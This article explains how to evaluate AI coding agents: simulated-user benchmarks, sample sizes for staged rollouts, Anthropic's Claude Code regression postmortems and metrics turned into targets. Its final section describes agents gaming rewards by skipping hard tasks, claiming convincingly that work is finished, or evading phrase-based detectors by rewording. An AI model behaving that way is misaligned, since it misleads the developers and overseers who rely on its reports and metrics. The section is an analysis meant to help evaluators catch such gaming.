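Opus 4.8 must have succeeded in exactly one of its two runs on about 22% of the tasks, and GLM-5.1 on about 34%. A team that runs each test once could easily mistake this variation for a difference between versions. The number of tasks is also small, so the 95% interval around the 63% figure is wide, from about 55% to 71%. The gap between the top two models is five or six tasks.

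Across the seven models, those with higher success rates received fewer corrections (a correlation of −0.92). Wu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that stronger agents give users a better experience. But the simulated user objects when work is incomplete or wrong, so agents that fail more often will almost inevitably receive more corrections.

#### Checking that the tests are fair

Wu and colleagues scored the code from the original sessions the same way as the agents' code. The original code passed on 73 of the 93 tasks where it was usable (78%). Some of the original solutions were incomplete, but about 35% of the unmet goals concerned the process, such as explaining the change to the user. No code can meet such a goal, so every agent loses points for it. The shared rubric still allows comparisons between agents, but a team building its own tests should remove goals like these.

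The simulated user also conveyed only 71% to 74% of the original requests, weighted by how fully it covered each one. Because this share varied little between agents, the omissions probably didn't favour any of them, though the tasks differ somewhat from what the original users asked for.

In another check, four people read pairs of conversations, one with the real user and one with the simulated user, and tried to pick the real one. They picked the simulated one 46% of the time, and the 95% interval (40.5% to 51.6%) includes the 50% expected from guessing. The 312 judgments covered only 52 tasks, so they aren't independent and the interval should probably be wider. A simulated user can also sound real without objecting to the same faults as a real user. The simulated user in this check can't interrupt the agent, edit the code or see what a web page looks like.

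*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) simulates the user by generating new replies from the user's intentions and criteria, so the simulated user can respond to work unlike anything in the recording. *VibeSWEBench* avoids simulation by turning failed sessions into single-turn tasks that include the human's real correction. These tasks test whether an agent can act on a correction, but not whether it would have needed one.

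A team can apply simpler checks to its own tests. If the agent's login fix locked out customers with old account records, the test should include such records. The faulty version should fail the test, while the repaired version and a correct repair written differently should both pass.

#### How much the simulated user matters

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) takes 75 tasks from existing benchmarks and uses *SWE-chat* only to design the simulated user. The simulated user is based on the dataset's most common type of user, the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and makes precise corrections. It starts with a vague request, inspects the agent's files and reveals the requirements gradually. *SWE-INTERACT* then uses the original benchmarks' tests to check whether the final code is correct.

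| Agent | Success with full instructions | Success with the simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% |

The two best agents solved about half as many tasks when they had to learn the requirements through conversation as when they had full instructions. A language model labeled the causes of the failures. Forgotten requirements and technical mistakes each made up about a third of the labels. About 12% were for a fault in the benchmark, where the simulated user never mentioned a requirement that the tests checked. This fault probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Even if it caused a quarter of Opus 4.8's failures and all of those became successes, the agent would solve 45% of the tasks, still below its 50.7% with full instructions.

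The choice of simulated user can affect which agent comes first. When Opus 4.7 played the user, GPT 5.5 solved 25.3% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 solved 22.7%. When GPT 5.5 played the user, Opus 4.8 solved 30.7% and GPT 5.5 solved 24.0%. As the user, GPT 5.5 inspected the agents' files about five times as often as Opus 4.7 did and gave more detailed criticism. Each run had only 75 tasks, so the reversal could be due to chance. A team should still use the same simulated user for every version it compares, then repeat the comparison with a different one.

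The user's manner also affects how many tasks an agent solves. Opus 4.8 solved 29.3% of the tasks with a neutral user who gives requirements when asked, compared with 22.7% with the nitpicker played by the same model. A team whose developers write full specifications probably won't see the same losses as one whose developers correct the agent repeatedly as it works.

### Releasing a change to a random share of users

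Offline tests cover only the problems somebody thought to include. A team can find out how a new version performs in ordinary work by giving it to a random subset of developers and leaving the rest on the old one. With enough developers, the two groups will have similar tasks, projects and habits, including those nobody recorded.

The number of sessions required depends on the difference the team wants to detect. Suppose 60% of sessions succeed with the old version, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 57%, using the usual 5% threshold for significance. The number of independent sessions in each group is:

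*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With *p*₁ = 0.60 and *p*₂ = 0.57, this gives about 4,200. A difference half as large would need about four times as many.

Sessions by the same developer are not independent, however, so the team has to multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of sessions per developer and *r* is the correlation between sessions by the same developer. With 20 sessions per developer and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, which raises the requirement to about 12,300 sessions per group.

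| Sessions per developer | Developers per group | Sessions per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,200 | 4,200 |
| 5 | 1,200 | 5,900 |
| 20 | 610 | 12,300 |
| 100 | 460 | 46,100 |

Collecting more sessions from the same people soon stops helping. With this correlation, the test needs over 420 developers per group however long it runs. If a company had 200 developers, split evenly and contributing 20 sessions each, the smallest fall it could reliably detect would be about 7.5 points.

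A smaller company could let each developer use both versions in alternating weeks, in random order. This removes most of the variation between people, but habits formed with one version can carry over to the next. If developers share a repository, the team may have to assign them to versions as a group, because one person's agent will work on code that another's wrote.

The analysis should count every developer in the group the team assigned them to, even those who switched back. Otherwise, a version that drives away its most frustrated users will look better than it is, because their results are left out. The team should also choose one main metric in advance. If it checks 20 unrelated metrics at the 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Stopping the test on the first day the result looks significant also produces more false alarms.

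Failing to find a difference between versions isn't evidence that the new one is safe to roll out more widely. If the estimated change is a one-point fall, with an interval from a four-point fall to a two-point rise, the new version could still be noticeably worse. A team that can't accept a loss of more than two points should keep collecting data.

Rare harms need a different rule because detecting a rise in destructive actions from 0.1% to 0.2% of sessions would take about 23,500 independent sessions per group. If the new version deletes a production database, the team should withdraw it and investigate rather than wait for the test to finish.

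### Regressions in Claude Code

Anthropic has published accounts of two periods when Claude got worse for some users and the company's tests missed the problem. The first, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), covers three infrastructure bugs in August and September of that year. One bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, then 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

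Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, so they had trouble finding examples.

Anthropic normally releases changes to small groups first, but a fault this rare would be hard to detect in them. Suppose 60% of requests normally succeed and the 0.8% that go to the wrong server all fail. The overall success rate would fall by only about half a percentage point, and detecting that drop would take about 164,000 independent requests per group. The fault would be much easier to find if the log recorded which server handled each request, because an analyst could then compare the two kinds of server.

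#### Three changes in 2026

The second account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concerns changes to Claude Code rather than to the servers:

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Days | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the default reasoning effort from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | 34 | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Clear old reasoning when a user resumes an idle session | 26 March to 10 April | 15 | A bug cleared it again on every later turn |
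| Tell the model to write shorter messages | 16 to 20 April | 4 | The quality of its code fell |

Testing failed to prevent each problem for a different reason. Anthropic knew that medium effort made the model slightly less capable, but misjudged how much users would mind. The second change had a bug that appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The change passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests and internal use. An unrelated change to the display also hid the bug in most command-line sessions, and Anthropic took over a week to find the cause.

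Anthropic tested the instruction for several weeks before the third change and found no regression. It later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Small drops are easy to miss. If two versions each attempt the same 500 tasks once and about 60% of attempts succeed, chance alone would often produce a three-point gap. Running each task many times on both versions would reduce this noise.

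None of the three changes affected Anthropic's API, so evaluations that queried the model through it, without Claude Code's own prompt and session handling, would have missed them all. InfoQ (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff were using different builds from the public.

#### What users' logs showed

Some users had noticed a decline much earlier. Fortune (2026) reported complaints and cancelled subscriptions. The most detailed evidence came from *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), which presents Claude's analysis of 6,852 session files from one user. InfoQ attributes the analysis to Stella Laurenzo.

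| | 30 January to 12 February | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 |

These figures are good evidence that the agent's behaviour changed on these projects, but they don't show why. The user ran one to three sessions at once in February, and five to ten or more across ten projects in early March. Interruptions could have risen because the agents got worse, because the tasks were different, or because one person was supervising too many agents. The early period also contains only about 1,200 edits, while the later one contains about 15,000.

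The analysis attributes the decline to a reduction in the model's reasoning and links it to a March update that hid the reasoning from users. The weekly figures fit this date poorly, because files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February. That week was also more than two weeks before the first of the three changes Anthropic later identified, so those changes can't explain most of the fall either.

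Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team disputed the explanation in a Hacker News thread, *Issue*, posted by StanAngeloff, saying that the update changed only what users could see. In another exchange, Cherny, writing as bcherny, described five transcripts from a user who had complained. Telemetry showed that every request had used high effort, so the lower default was not the cause. In the transcripts, the turns in which the agent invented facts contained no reasoning, while turns with deep reasoning were correct. Five transcripts are too few to establish a cause, but they gave the team a specific fault to investigate.

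One of the user's measures shows how a detector can exaggerate a change. A script that looked for phrases such as "good stopping point" fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But benvanik had added each phrase after a particular incident in the later period. For a fair comparison, an analyst would have to run the finished list over the earlier transcripts too.

Anthropic promised to have more staff use the public build, test every prompt change on a broader set of evaluations, and release risky changes gradually. A company that depends on the agent should also log the exact version used in each session, because a weekly average can mix several versions. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), for example, lists new versions of Claude Code on 17 and 18 April. The version number wouldn't reveal a fault in Anthropic's servers. Running the same small set of tasks every day through the ordinary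 program could reveal faults in either the servers or a new version, if they were large enough.

### When a metric becomes a target

A metric can stop measuring quality once people or models have a reason to improve it. Anthropic's instruction to write shorter messages is a modest example. Length was easy to reduce, but doing so also made the code worse. A company that He and colleagues studied aimed to double its merged pull requests. Output rose as planned, but the share with a human review fell.

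The risk is greater in training, where a model makes many attempts and whatever earns a high score is reinforced. Some developers already train models on users' reactions or on simulations of them. Wu and colleagues cite *CollabLLM*, which uses a simulated user to estimate the rewards for training assistants. They also cite a study by Suh and colleagues, who found that training with simulated users based on real behaviour produced better assistants than training with ones that were only assigned a role.

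Suppose a company rewards its agent with 1 point when the developer keeps its code, takes away 1 point when the developer rejects it, and gives 0 when the agent asks a question instead of writing code. The agent has 60 easy tasks, on which it succeeds 90% of the time, and 40 hard ones, on which it succeeds 30% of the time.

| | Attempts every task | Attempts only easy tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Changes kept | 66 of 100 (66%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |
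| Total reward | 32 | 48 |
| Tasks completed | 66 | 54 |

Training would favour the agent that avoids hard tasks. The agent would look like a great improvement on a dashboard that tracks kept code, although developers would get less done. Measuring completed tasks as a share of all tasks started would reveal the problem.

Missing data can have a similar effect. If the company drops every session that ends in a malformed tool call, a failure isn't counted when the agent makes such a call just before failing. Dropping those sessions would bias the estimate in an evaluation, and in training it would teach the agent to make more malformed calls.

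Other metrics have their own weaknesses:

| Target | How to improve it without doing better work | What to check as well |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer corrections from users | Claim convincingly that the work is finished | Faults in a random sample of uncorrected turns |
| Higher merge rate | Open only small, safe pull requests | Issues resolved |
| Fewer errors per checked file | Check only the easy files | Errors in a random sample of all files |
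| Higher score on rebuilt sessions | Learn the particular tasks | New tasks from recent sessions |

The last row matters for benchmarks that researchers build from public sessions, because later models may train on the same repositories and transcripts. A company can keep its own tests private and replace some of them regularly.

benvanik suggests that Anthropic could use phrases like "good stopping point" as an early warning across all users. This might work as long as nobody trains the model to avoid the phrases. After such training, the agent could stop just as early in different words, and the warning would disappear. A company that trains on one measure should therefore keep another out of training. If the share of kept code rises by ten points while blind reviewers find as many faults as before, the agent has probably learned to get its code kept rather than to write better code.
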